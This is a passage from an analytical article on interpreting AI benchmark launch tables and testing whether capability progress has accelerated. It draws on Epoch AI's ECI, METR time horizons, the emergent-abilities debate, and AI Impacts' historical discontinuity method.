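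The benchmark gives one point for the expected answer and none for anything else. If the errors made the expected answers wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 31 out of 50 (62%) on the old Tier 4. A chart that joins old scores to new ones would then show a rise in June even if no model had improved. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post, reports that all scores rose and rankings stayed broadly the same. OpenAI avoided the problem by using version 2 for every model in its row.

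Epoch AI normally scores models on 41 of the 43 problems, leaving out the two that are public. Astra's 97.6% matches 40 correct answers and Fable 5.1's 87.8% matches 36, so the ten-point lead comes from four problems. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which is a reason to look for similar gains on tests OpenAI has not seen.

A test can become less reliable as it ages, because its answers may be in newer models' training data. OpenAI had this concern about the historical software flaws in ExploitBench, so it built the set of vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. Astra scored 100% on the old set and 39% on the new one. Some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions, so the difference can't be attributed to prior exposure alone.

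Replacing an easy benchmark with a hard one can lower scores without any drop in ability. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a version of the original OSWorld, whose tasks typically take a person two minutes, and 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0, where the median task takes 1.6 hours.

### Why equal gains produce unequal scores

Even a perfectly fair table has a scale problem. Under the ECI's item-response formula, a model's expected score P depends on the gap between its ability θ and the test's difficulty b, multiplied by the test's slope a. With a = 1 and b = 0, equal gains in ability give these scores:

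| Ability θ | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Gain on the previous column (points) | – | 10 | 38 | 38 | 10 |

The same improvement raises a score by 38 points in the middle of the scale and by 10 at either end. Scores therefore seem to jump when models reach a test's level of difficulty and flatten once they pass it. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the trade-off for test designers. Questions of similar difficulty detect small changes, but only over a narrow range. Mixing difficulties widens the range but leaves few questions at each level, so the results are noisy.

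A reader can partly undo the distortion by converting scores to log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), which under the formula equals a(θ − b). Astra scored 1.4 percentage points higher than Sol on both GPQA Diamond, a science test, and DeepSWE. In log-odds, the gain was 0.32 on GPQA Diamond (94.6% to 96.0%) but only 0.07 on DeepSWE (72.7% to 74.1%). To get the gain in ability, the reader must still divide each figure by that test's slope, a. Epoch AI publishes fitted curves that show the expected score on each benchmark for any ECI value, so readers can easily see which tests can still separate the newest models.

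The method fails when scores are close to 100%. On the 41 private FrontierMath problems, going from 40 correct to 41 would raise the log-odds from 3.7 to infinity. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so nobody can tell whether it barely reached full marks or could have solved much harder problems. A saturated row like this gives only a lower limit on the size of the step, and the next model cannot show a gain there, however good it is.

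Tasks with many steps distort the scale further. If a task needs ten correct steps in a row, each with an independent chance p of success, the chance of finishing it is p¹⁰. Raising p from 90% to 95% to 98% raises the chance of finishing from 35% to 60% to 82%. A user might hardly notice the 8-point improvement per step, but it more than doubles the rate of finished work.

The steps in a real task are not independent, so the calculation can greatly exaggerate the effect. OSWorld 2.0 has about 27 checkpoints per task. If Opus 4.8 passed each one independently with a probability of 54.8%, it would complete fewer than one task in ten million. It completed about one in five, because its successes and failures cluster in particular tasks.

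### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued over this point before launch tables made it a public issue. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. The paper plotted performance against model size, measured for example by the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), rather than release date. The same problem of interpretation arises, because the plots have only a few points along the horizontal axis and a sharp rise between two of them.

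A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) offered another explanation. If the chance of getting each token right rises smoothly with size, a metric that requires a whole string of correct tokens multiplies those chances together, as in the ten-step example, and the score rises late and steeply. The paper tested this on four sizes of GPT-3 with two arithmetic tasks. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped at the largest size, but scoring the same outputs by how many tokens needed correcting showed smooth improvement. More test questions showed that even the small models did better than chance.

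"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found signs of emergence under at most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. It also produced artificial "emergent" abilities in image models by scoring smooth improvement against a threshold. It concluded that the reported cases likely came from how researchers analysed the results, but did not claim that language models can't have emergent abilities.

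Critics accepted part of this and disputed the rest. Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people often want exact answers. Somebody who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and 37 is of little use. He also noted that some tasks still showed a jump when scored with partial credit, and that nobody had proven a way to predict the sharp metric from the smooth one. Even if testing more model sizes filled in the curve, he argued, a rise after a flat stretch still could not be extrapolated from the flat part. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist interviewed by Quanta Magazine (2024), said the 2023 paper doesn't explain which metrics will jump, or when.

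In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci question the smooth metric, which counts the tokens that need correcting. If a model answers 2724 when the sum is 9724, only one token is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), trained models of three sizes and still found sharp rises under continuous metrics once the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, fell below a threshold. Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random starting point. Near the critical size, runs either failed or succeeded, and the share that succeeded grew smoothly with size, so a single series of models could look smooth or abrupt by chance. Sun and Wang (2025), however, found no sharp transitions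 across twelve benchmarks when they analysed thousands of publicly available models instead of a few famous ones.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them. If a jump in a launch table disappears when answers get partial credit, it is weak evidence of a sudden change in the model, though what people can use the model for may still have changed suddenly. Jumps that appear under several metrics deserve more attention.

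### A checklist for a launch table

1. Replace the company's baseline with the best earlier score from any developer, and note the dates of both models.
2. Find the median gain over all rows, look for empty cells, and compare the results with an independent evaluator's.
3. Read the footnotes for differences in harness, reasoning effort, tools, prompts, and time or turn limits. Compare only scores with the same settings.
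4. Check whether the score means full completion or partial credit, and how the evaluators treated cheating.
5. Confirm that both scores come from the same version and subset of the test, and convert small gains into a number of tasks.
6. Treat scores near 0% or 100% as limits, and compare the remaining ones in log-odds or on an index such as the ECI.
7. If a large step remains, look for it on a fresh test that the developer did not fund or build.

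## Measuring a step against the time that had passed

After checking the scores, a reader still has to compare the step with the time it took. The calculation needs the size of the step, the release gap and the pace of progress before the step. Dividing the step by the earlier pace gives the time that the same gain would have taken at the old rate. Subtracting the time that actually passed leaves the surplus:

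surplus = (step ÷ previous yearly pace) − release gap in years.

A model with a surplus of zero came out on schedule, even if its step was the largest so far. A positive surplus means the model was early, and a negative one means it was late.

*Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, used this calculation to look for sudden jumps in the history of technology. In its example, a record that had been rising by 2 units a year stood at 600 units five years ago, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that have passed leaves a surplus of 95 years, which the group calls a discontinuity.

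Because the formula subtracts the elapsed time, if a record stands still for a century and then rises at once by a century's worth of progress, AI Impacts does not count the rise as a discontinuity. The same subtraction removes the effect of release gaps from a series of AI models.

### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts calls a surplus of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large. Estimating the previous pace was the hard part. For each data point, the researchers chose a stretch of earlier history, treated its growth as either linear or exponential, and took the average pace between its first and last points. They switched to a faster pace only after two fast steps in a row, so a single jump did not change their estimate.

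They also needed rules for sparse data. They did not judge a point with fewer than two earlier points, or one where they suspected earlier records were missing. If they knew only that an advance had happened between 2010 and 2015, they dated it to 2015. Sometimes they used a related series to limit how fast a record could have been rising. For the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, they had no full list of the world's largest ships, so they used the largest warships of the British Royal Navy. Three years before the *Great Eastern*, the world's largest ship was only about 4% heavier than the navy's largest, so the overall record could not have been rising much faster than the navy's. At the navy's pace, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early.

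Even with these rules, sparse data produced discontinuities that meant little. The group had one figure for European book production every 50 or 100 years, and measured four discontinuities of more than a century in that series. One followed the invention of the printing press, but it was not much larger than others in nearby centuries. A trend based on one data point per century will often be off by a century. A researcher therefore judged each discontinuity separately and labelled it "robust" only if it clearly departed from an established trend.

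Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports ten events that caused large and robust discontinuities:

- the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt
- the *Great Eastern*
- the first two transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, a German cannon of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental missile
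- a superconductor that worked at a much higher temperature than earlier ones

Nuclear weapons are among the clearest cases of a real break. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful, which put them roughly 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend.

Some of the other jumps depend on the choice of measure. The first telegraph cable was about 2,000 years ahead of the trend for sending a 140-character message, but it was so slow that a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

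Grace gives the number of trends as 37 in one place and 38 in another. AI Impacts' main results page, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), gives 38. Of these, 12 (32%) had at least one large, robust discontinuity. That share overstates how common such jumps are, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain one. They collected about ninety suggestions, partly by asking on Facebook and Quora and by searching for pictures of abrupt graphs. AI Impacts therefore treats its figures as a loose upper limit.

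Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with lasting changes in growth rate. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She describes this as a quick observation that somebody should check. If it is right, a large surplus is a reason to watch the next few releases closely.

Two of the trends concerned AI, one in the strength of chess programs and the other in image recognition. Neither had a discontinuity of more than ten years. In a 2012 image recognition contest, the neural network AlexNet was a few years ahead of the previous trend, although that trend was based on only two years of results.

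A surplus of even a few years would be enormous for a language model. At 14 points a year, a ten-year surplus on the ECI would take a step of more than 140 points, but all the models in Epoch AI's September 2026 table, from the weakest to Claude Fable 5, lie within 108 points of each other. For current AI, the surplus has to be measured in months, and the threshold has to be based on how much models normally vary.

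### GPT-5 and o1-mini

GPT-5 and o1-mini show how different two record-setting steps can be. The scores and dates come from Epoch AI.

| | GPT-5 | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| ECI score | 150.0 | 136.6 |
| Previous record | o3-pro, 147.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0 |
| Step | 2.5 points | 6.6 points |
| Previous pace | 14 points a year | 6 points a year |
| Time the step would take at that pace | 65 days | 404 days |
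| Release gap | 58 days | 84 days |
| Surplus in time | 7 days | 320 days |
| Surplus in points | 0.3 | 5.3 |

GPT-5 was a week ahead of the trend, a gap too small to measure reliably. o1-mini was more than ten months ahead, and the old pace explains only a fifth of its step. Although o1-mini's step was less than three times the size of GPT-5's, the part that the old pace doesn't explain was about 45 times as large.

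The last row gives the surplus in points, which is the step minus the pace multiplied by the gap. Points are convenient for comparing models on one index, but comparing different measures requires converting the surplus to time. For METR's time horizon, the step is measured in doublings. On METR's original tasks, the horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 to 94 minutes for o3, or one doubling every 6.1 months. GPT-5's 138 minutes was 0.55 of a doubling above o3, or 3.4 months of progress at that pace. GPT-5 came out 3.7 months after o3, about ten days later than the pace implied. It was very near its trend on both measures.

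### Which earlier pace to use

The result for o1-mini depends heavily on the figure used for the pace before it, and several are defensible. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, found that the pace nearly doubled in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. The table compares the same 6.6-point step with different paces.

| Previous pace (points a year) | Where it comes from | Surplus of o1-mini |
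|---|---|---|
| 3 | The records from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first to last | 24 months |
| 6 | Epoch AI's line through the non-reasoning records | 10½ months |
| 8 | Epoch AI's earlier estimate for the years before April 2024 | 7 months |
| 15 | Epoch AI's earlier estimate for the period after April 2024 | 2½ months |

None of these is ideal. The first uses only what a reader could have known when o1-mini came out, as AI Impacts would, but it relies on GPT-4's score, which is very uncertain. Across Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4, the pace up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have been anything from zero to 7 points a year. The second uses non-reasoning models up to February 2025, so nobody could have calculated it in September 2024. The last is circular, because o1-mini and its successors helped to produce the 15-point pace. The 6-point pace is the most reasonable of the four, since it describes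 models of the older kind and o1-mini did not affect it. o1-mini was early at all four paces, by anywhere from a few months to two years.

The size of a jump also depends on the shape of the curve it is measured against. The estimate that the *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of the trend assumes exponential growth. Grace points out that the navy's ships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, which steepens towards a fixed date. On that curve the ship was only 11 or 13 years early. An analyst who fits a straight line to an accelerating trend will be repeatedly surprised by new models.

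A very slow earlier pace causes the opposite problem, because dividing by a rate close to zero gives a huge surplus. The Washington Monument of 1884 was less than 20% taller than the tallest Egyptian pyramid, but the height record had barely risen in between, so AI Impacts measured a discontinuity of more than a century.

The ECI has a similar stretch in the year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, when the record rose by only 0.3 points. At that pace, GPT-4 Turbo's gain of 1.1 points six weeks later would look more than three years early. But the scores are too noisy to estimate a pace from only two earlier scores.

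### How far the scores could be off

Epoch AI's 90% intervals for recent leading models usually extend 2 to 3 points either side of the central score. Dividing an error in points by the pace of progress converts it to time, so an error of 2.5 points is about two months at the current pace of 14 points a year, but five months at the older pace of 6 points a year. Surpluses from slow periods are therefore less certain, as well as larger.

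GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have no intervals because their scores define the scale. Any error in measuring those two models shows up in the intervals of the others. The interval for o3-pro runs from 146.0 to 151.3. At the low end, GPT-5's step would be 4.0 points and its surplus about seven weeks. At the high end, GPT-5 would score below o3-pro and be three months late. A surplus of one week is therefore indistinguishable from zero.

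o1-mini still has a clear surplus under the same check. Its interval runs from 133.0 to 138.0, so the surplus is three to thirteen months at the 6-point pace.

In most comparisons, both models' scores are uncertain. If the errors were independent, the uncertainty in the step would be about 1.4 times that of a single score, or about three months of progress at the current pace. The actual uncertainty may be somewhat smaller, because the two models took many of the same tests and an unusual test can push both scores in the same direction.

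### Measuring from a line

The formula treats the previous record as if it lay exactly on the trend, but it usually doesn't. Suppose that each model's score is the value of the trend line on its release date plus a deviation, which is positive for strong models and negative for weak ones. The step between two models is then

step = pace × gap + new model's deviation − old model's deviation.

Putting this into the surplus formula cancels the gap:

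surplus = (new model's deviation − old model's deviation) ÷ pace.

The surplus therefore depends on two models. The first records after o1-mini show how misleading this can be. In the table, a plus sign means early and a minus sign means late, assuming a trend of 14 points a year.

| Model | Surplus over the previous record | Distance from Epoch AI's fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | +61 days | +43 days |
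| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −53 days | −11 days |
| o3 | +47 days | +36 days |
| o3-pro | −43 days | −8 days |
| GPT-5 | +7 days | −2 days |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was only 11 days behind the trend line. Measured from the previous record, o1, it looks almost two months late, mostly because o1 was strong for its date. The next model, o3, then looks better than it was because Gemini 2.5 Pro was slightly weak. The gain from one record to the next can be larger or smaller than the elapsed time predicts while the trend stays the same.

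The effect is even sharper in METR's results. Measured from Claude Opus 4.1, released two days before it, GPT-5 was seven weeks early instead of ten days late, because two days is too short for any visible gain. The last record is also the highest of many noisy scores, so it is more likely to be too high than too low.

A fitted line reduces these problems because it averages the deviations of many models. Across all thirteen reasoning models that set a record up to June 2026, the scatter around Epoch AI's line is about 1.2 points, or one month of progress. The surpluses over the previous record have a scatter of about 40 days, as expected from subtracting two noisy numbers. A new record that arrives one month ahead of the line, or six weeks early when measured from the last record, is therefore not unusual.

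The line also changes the result for o1-mini, which was about eight months ahead of the non-reasoning line. That is a better estimate of how early it was than the ten-month surplus, which also includes the roughly two months by which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was behind the line.

Eight months is still a lot, but Epoch AI also calculates how far the next model on a trend could plausibly fall from the line. It refits the line to 500 resampled versions of the scores, adds the usual scatter of models around each line, and takes the range that covers 90% of the results. For non-reasoning models on o1-mini's release date, that range was about 127 to 138, and o1-mini scored 136.6, near the top but inside it. The range is wide because the early scores are uncertain, so a reader in September 2024 could not have ruled out that o1-mini was an unusually good model on the old trend.

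A model included in the fit, as GPT-5 is here, pulls the line towards itself and so looks closer to the trend than it was. A fair test fits the line only to earlier models and extends it to the new release date, though the line becomes more uncertain the further it extends. This makes little difference for GPT-5. The records before it, from o1-mini to o3-pro, rose by an average of 14.7 points a year, and at that pace GPT-5 was four days early relative to o3-pro.

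### Testing every new record

Some models will look exceptional by chance if people test enough of them. Suppose that a reader raises the alarm whenever a new record is so far above the trend that ordinary scatter would put it there only 5% of the time. Twelve models have broken the record since o1-mini in Epoch AI's September table. If the trend never changed and each test is independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

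1 − 0.95¹² = 46%.

If each change of leader has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one among the 17 changes between February 2024 and June 2026 is 58%, assuming they are independent. Checking more measures raises that chance. A launch table with 33 rows gives 33 opportunities to find a surprising gain, but the rows are related, so the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly than it would if they were independent.

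People rarely count these tests, because they do the calculation only for models that made the news. The same selection inflated AI Impacts' share of trends with jumps. A model that attracts attention because its step looked large is likely to have a large surplus even if the trend hasn't changed, so the number of tests should include all the models nobody checked.

One remedy is a stricter threshold. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at about 5% over twelve records, each test must have a false-alarm rate of about 0.4%. If the scatter follows a bell curve, this raises the threshold from 1.9 points above the line to about 3 points, or from seven weeks early to eleven. Thirteen models are too few to establish how often extreme deviations happen, so a cautious reader would set it higher. A stricter threshold also means that smaller real jumps go unnoticed.

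The other remedy is to wait for a second model. AI Impacts waited for one before adopting a faster pace. If each record has an independent 5% chance of being a false alarm, the chance of two in a row among twelve records is less than 3%. Records have come about 53 days apart on average since o1-mini, so waiting takes roughly two months.

The second model has to be compared with the old trend line, not with the first surprising model. After a jump in level, the second model beats the first by only about as much as the old trend predicts for the time between them. A reader who measured only from the first model would conclude that the jump had been a fluke, even though both models would still be well above the old line.

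The doubt about o1-mini ended when o1 came out 96 days later. o1 scored 142.7, above the range for non-reasoning models on that date, which ended at about 139. It was almost 17 months ahead of the old trend line, twice as far as o1-mini had been, but two models are too few to show whether the pace itself had changed.

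## Testing whether the trend itself has changed

Analysts test whether the pace itself changed in 2024 by checking whether two lines fit a longer series of models better than one.

### One line or two

The analyst first fits a straight line to the record scores by minimising the residual sum of squares (RSS), the total of the squared distances between the scores and the line. The analyst then refits the line with a change of slope at some date and calculates the RSS again. A computer repeats this for many dates and keeps the date that gives the lowest RSS.

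The line with a bend never loses this comparison. As *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) explains, it can always copy the single line by keeping the same slope on both sides of the break, so it fits at least as well whatever the data. The analyst therefore has to penalise the extra flexibility. Two common scores do this, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). With n data points and k quantities to estimate,

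AIC = n ln(RSS / n) + 2k

BIC = n ln(RSS / n) + k ln n.

A lower score is better. A straight line has k = 2 fitted parameters, its level and slope. A line with one bend has k = 4, because the fit also estimates the second slope and the date of the bend.

Epoch AI ran this test on the ECI with data up to December 2025. With 17 record scores, the bend had to reduce the RSS by at least 21% to improve the AIC and by at least 28% to improve the BIC. Epoch AI's published scores imply a reduction of about 42%. The best date for the bend was 8 April 2024, when the trend steepened from about 8 to about 15 points a year, the rates the previous section used for o1-mini. Epoch AI describes this as an acceleration of about 90%.

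The difference in BIC corresponds to odds of roughly 5.7 to 1 in favour of the bend. Someone who started out thinking a single line was four times as likely as a bend would end up only 59% confident in a break. The true odds are probably lower than 5.7 to 1, because the computer tried 5,000 dates, and the penalty for one extra parameter doesn't fully account for how easily such a wide search can find a bend in random scatter.

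Epoch AI also repeated the analysis on 2,000 random resamplings of its data. The trend with a bend had the better AIC in 90% of them and the better BIC in about 80%. The 90% interval for the speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times, so the data support an acceleration but leave its size uncertain. The interval for the date of the bend ran from March 2023 to August 2024, ending just before o1-mini came out.

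A break test also can't tell a sudden bend from a gradual curve. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* proves that if the true trend curves smoothly upwards, the test will almost certainly report a break once there is enough data. For example, in the LessWrong post *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations so here*, a smooth curve fitted METR's time horizons much better than a straight line on the logarithmic scale, but an automatic search also found a break, in March 2024.

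### Predicting models that the fit has not seen

AIC and BIC judge a curve on the same data that the analyst used to draw it. A more demanding test is to hide the later models, fit the curve to the earlier ones, and measure how well it predicts the hidden scores. Epoch AI did this in its April 2026 study for four measures of capability:

- the ECI, which it extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
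- an index of mathematical ability, built from FrontierMath and several easier tests
- an index built from the WeirdML machine-learning problems.

It compared eight curves on each measure. In the table, y is the score, t is the time in years, and the fit estimates the values of the other letters.

| Curve | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Possible change in both level and pace |
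| Line with a bend | One or two segments, whichever has the lower BIC | Possible change of pace at one date |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Pace rises steadily |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Pace rises without limit |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Pace grows by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b / (t₀ − t) | Score becomes infinite at date t₀ |

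For the ECI, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and predicted the scores of the ones that followed. It then added the next model to the fit, predicted the rest again, and repeated this to the end of the data. In this method, called expanding-window cross-validation, each prediction uses only earlier scores, as a real forecast would.

The study measured each curve's typical error on models released in the next six months. It also tested the next model alone and periods of three, nine and twelve months, but six months was chosen in advance, so the study could not simply report whichever period gave the most striking result.

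Epoch AI then checked how easily the winner could change. It removed one model at a time and ranked the curves again. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials joined a group of best-performing curves. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate check, not a formal statistical test.

The reasoning split did best on the ECI, METR's horizon and the mathematics index. The one-off jump and the two to three times steeper trend in the first section are based on this result. A single line did best on WeirdML, which had only a short run of earlier data. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies have not trained their recent models for such conditions.

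The result has two weaknesses. First, the analysts knew by 2026 that reasoning models had been important, so they knew where to divide the data. Cross-validation leaves the later scores out of the fitting, but this knowledge could still affect which curves the analysts chose. Second, several of the accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the split, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

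Curves that fit past data similarly well can give very different forecasts. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, another forum analysis, fitted four curves to METR's 2026 results and found that they described the data about equally well. On the straight line, the 50% time horizon reaches one month in September 2028 and 125 years in July 2032. On the quadratic, it reaches those lengths in November 2027 and December 2029.

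### Why Epoch AI joined up the records

The study prepared the data for each measure in four ways:

1. Only the models that set a record on release.
2. The main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record.
3. The best score available on each day, which stays flat between records.
4. The same daily series, but with straight lines between records.

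The straight lines in the fourth version solve the problem described in the first section, where a flat record line moves closer to the trend as releases become more frequent. Suppose the trend rises by 14 points a year, and developers release one model a year for two years, then one a month for two more years. The table shows the average daily value in each year, counting from the first release.

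| Year | Releases | Flat between records | Gain | Straight lines between records | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yearly | 0.0 | – | 7.0 | – |
| 2 | Yearly | 14.0 | 14.0 | 21.0 | 14.0 |
| 3 | Monthly | 34.4 | 20.4 | 35.0 | 14.0 |
| 4 | Monthly | 48.4 | 14.0 | 49.0 | 14.0 |

With flat stretches, the third year appears to bring almost 50% more progress than usual. With straight lines, the false acceleration disappears.

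Frequent releases also distort a fit. If every release counts equally, a month with five releases has five times the influence of a month with one. Epoch AI therefore also calculated the prediction errors day by day.

A daily series turns about twenty releases into hundreds of points that are not independent evidence. Removing a single day would change almost nothing, so for the daily versions Epoch AI removed a continuous tenth of the data at a time. Its main conclusions held in all four versions.

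### What changed in 2024

The published estimates agree that progress sped up but differ on when and by how much.

| Analysis | Measure | Break | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Early version of the ECI | April 2024 | 1.95 times |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | ECI | April 2024 | 1.85 times |
| Same analysis | METR's horizon | October 2024 | 1.4 times |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Three of four measures | First reasoning models | 2 to 3 times |
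| Epoch AI, data to September 2026 | ECI | First reasoning models | Over 2 times (6 to 14 points a year) |

Anthropic calculates a similar ratio of slopes for its own index.

Searches for a break date mostly find one in the spring of 2024, months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* compared fitting one line with fitting two to METR's data, then repeated the comparison several thousand times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the points. Half of the estimated break dates fell between late February and early May 2024. Several models without long chains of reasoning were therefore already on the faster trend.

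Part of the explanation is that a line with a bend cannot show a sudden jump. Epoch AI's two lines from September 2026 are almost 5 points apart on the day o1-mini came out. Extended backwards, they cross in early February 2024. A fit that forces the two segments to meet has to start the steeper one well before the jump. A jump in September 2024 could therefore produce an estimated break in spring 2024, even if nothing unusual happened then.

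METR's results suggest that progress did speed up before September, though. On the original tasks, GPT-4 Turbo had a horizon of about 9 minutes in November 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, reached 19 minutes the following June. Its October update reached 30 minutes, ahead of the 22 minutes of o1-preview, one of OpenAI's first two reasoning models. These estimates have wide error bars. One commenter on the LessWrong post said people suspected Anthropic had already trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeds. Epoch AI also warns that its division into reasoning and non-reasoning models is imprecise, because developers increased both reinforcement learning and the computing power used to answer questions over the same few months.

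The size of the slope change depends heavily on GPT-4, because it came out almost a year before any other model on the slower line. Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis fits that line to GPT-4, released in March 2023, and nine models released between February 2024 and February 2025, ending with GPT-4.5. A line through only those nine rises at nearly 11 points a year instead of 6. Measured against that line, reasoning models improve about a third faster, instead of more than twice as fast.

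Leaving out GPT-4 is not obviously right either. The line would then start from Claude 3 Opus, which may have been weak for its date, and GPT-3.5's score also suggests that progress was slow before 2024. But the scores for both early models are very uncertain, so the old pace is poorly known. The jump in level is more certain, because o1-mini is about 4 points above even the steeper line and o1 is more than 7 points above it.

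### METR's doubling time depends on the start date

A simpler way to look for acceleration is to fit a single line to different parts of the series. If the pace has been constant, a later start should give roughly the same answer. METR published these doubling times in January 2026, with 95% confidence intervals where it gave them:

| Models included | Original tasks | 2026 tasks | Growth per year on the 2026 tasks |
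|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The doubling time gets shorter with each later start on both sets of tasks, as it would if progress had accelerated. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on the 2026 tasks when METR published the table. Depending on the start date, the trend would take the record to about 19, 37 or 93 hours a year after that model's release.

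The 89-day figure is the least certain of the three because it uses the fewest models. METR gave no interval for it, and only 11 models in total had set a record on the new tasks. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, said only that the trend "may have accelerated since 2024". *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post, notes that this suggestion relied on six data points. Choosing a start date after looking at the chart is also a way of searching for a break, but without the penalty that AIC or BIC would impose.

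Changing the tasks shortened the two later doubling times by about a fifth. The new tasks put older and newer models further apart, as the comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-5 showed, and this made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different things. METR's March 2026 correction has the opposite effect, but even a 20% cut to the newest model's horizon would add only a few days to the 89-day doubling time.

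### Are twenty data points enough?

In *Straight lines on graphs*, METR researcher Joel Becker doubts that reinforcement learning explains most of the apparent change in METR's trend. One reason is that the series has only about 20 effective data points, too few to reliably tell a trend break from ordinary scatter around a steady trend. He adds that luck becomes a less plausible explanation for the change as more models come out.

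Luck can no longer explain the whole change on the ECI. If the line for non-reasoning models had continued, the record in June 2026 would have been about 144, or about 151 on the steeper line without GPT-4. The actual record was 162.5. Thirteen record-setting reasoning models have also stayed close to their own line for 21 months, which would be very unlikely if they were just lucky.

Becker's warning still applies to the size and date of the break. Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.3 to 3.1 times in a single analysis, and removing one model can reduce the estimate from a doubling to a one-third increase. Agreement between the ECI, METR's horizon and the mathematics index is weaker evidence than it seems, because they are based on many of the same models. If a few of those models were unusually strong or weak, the trend would shift in all three measures.

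He offers two further explanations, and more data points would not settle either one. The first is that companies increasingly train their models on tasks like those that evaluators use, because companies and evaluators both need tasks that a computer can check easily. In that case the measured gains would be real, but progress across a broader range of work would be slower. The second is that METR's longest tasks may suit AI especially well, for example because some let the model check its score repeatedly as it works. The WeirdML result is compatible with the first explanation. To test that explanation properly, researchers would need a long series of scores on work that is hard to check automatically, which Epoch AI's study did not have.

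### How soon a new acceleration would show

Suppose that progress suddenly accelerates from 14 to 28 points a year. Each month adds about 1.2 points more than the old trend predicts, so the time until the excess reaches a given threshold is

time = threshold ÷ (new pace − old pace).

After 3 ÷ 14 of a year, or about 2.6 months, a new model would be 3 points above the old line, roughly the strict threshold for twelve records in the previous section. A one-off jump of 3 points with no change of pace would produce the same gap.

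| Months since the change | Excess if the pace doubles | Excess after a one-off jump |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| 12 | 14.0 | 3.0 |

Only later releases can distinguish the two cases, and ordinary scatter makes this slower than the table suggests. If individual models vary by about 1.2 points around the line, the difference between two of them varies by about 1.7. The excess would have to grow by twice that, another 3.4 points, before a reader could be fairly confident that the pace had changed. That takes nearly three more months, for a total of about five and a half, even if developers release models on exactly the right days.

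Five months after the last model in the fit, Epoch AI's prediction band extends about 6 points above the trend line. If the pace had doubled straight after that model, a new release would not have landed above the band until just over five months later. A 50% acceleration, from 14 to 21 points a year, would take five months to put releases even 3 points above the line.

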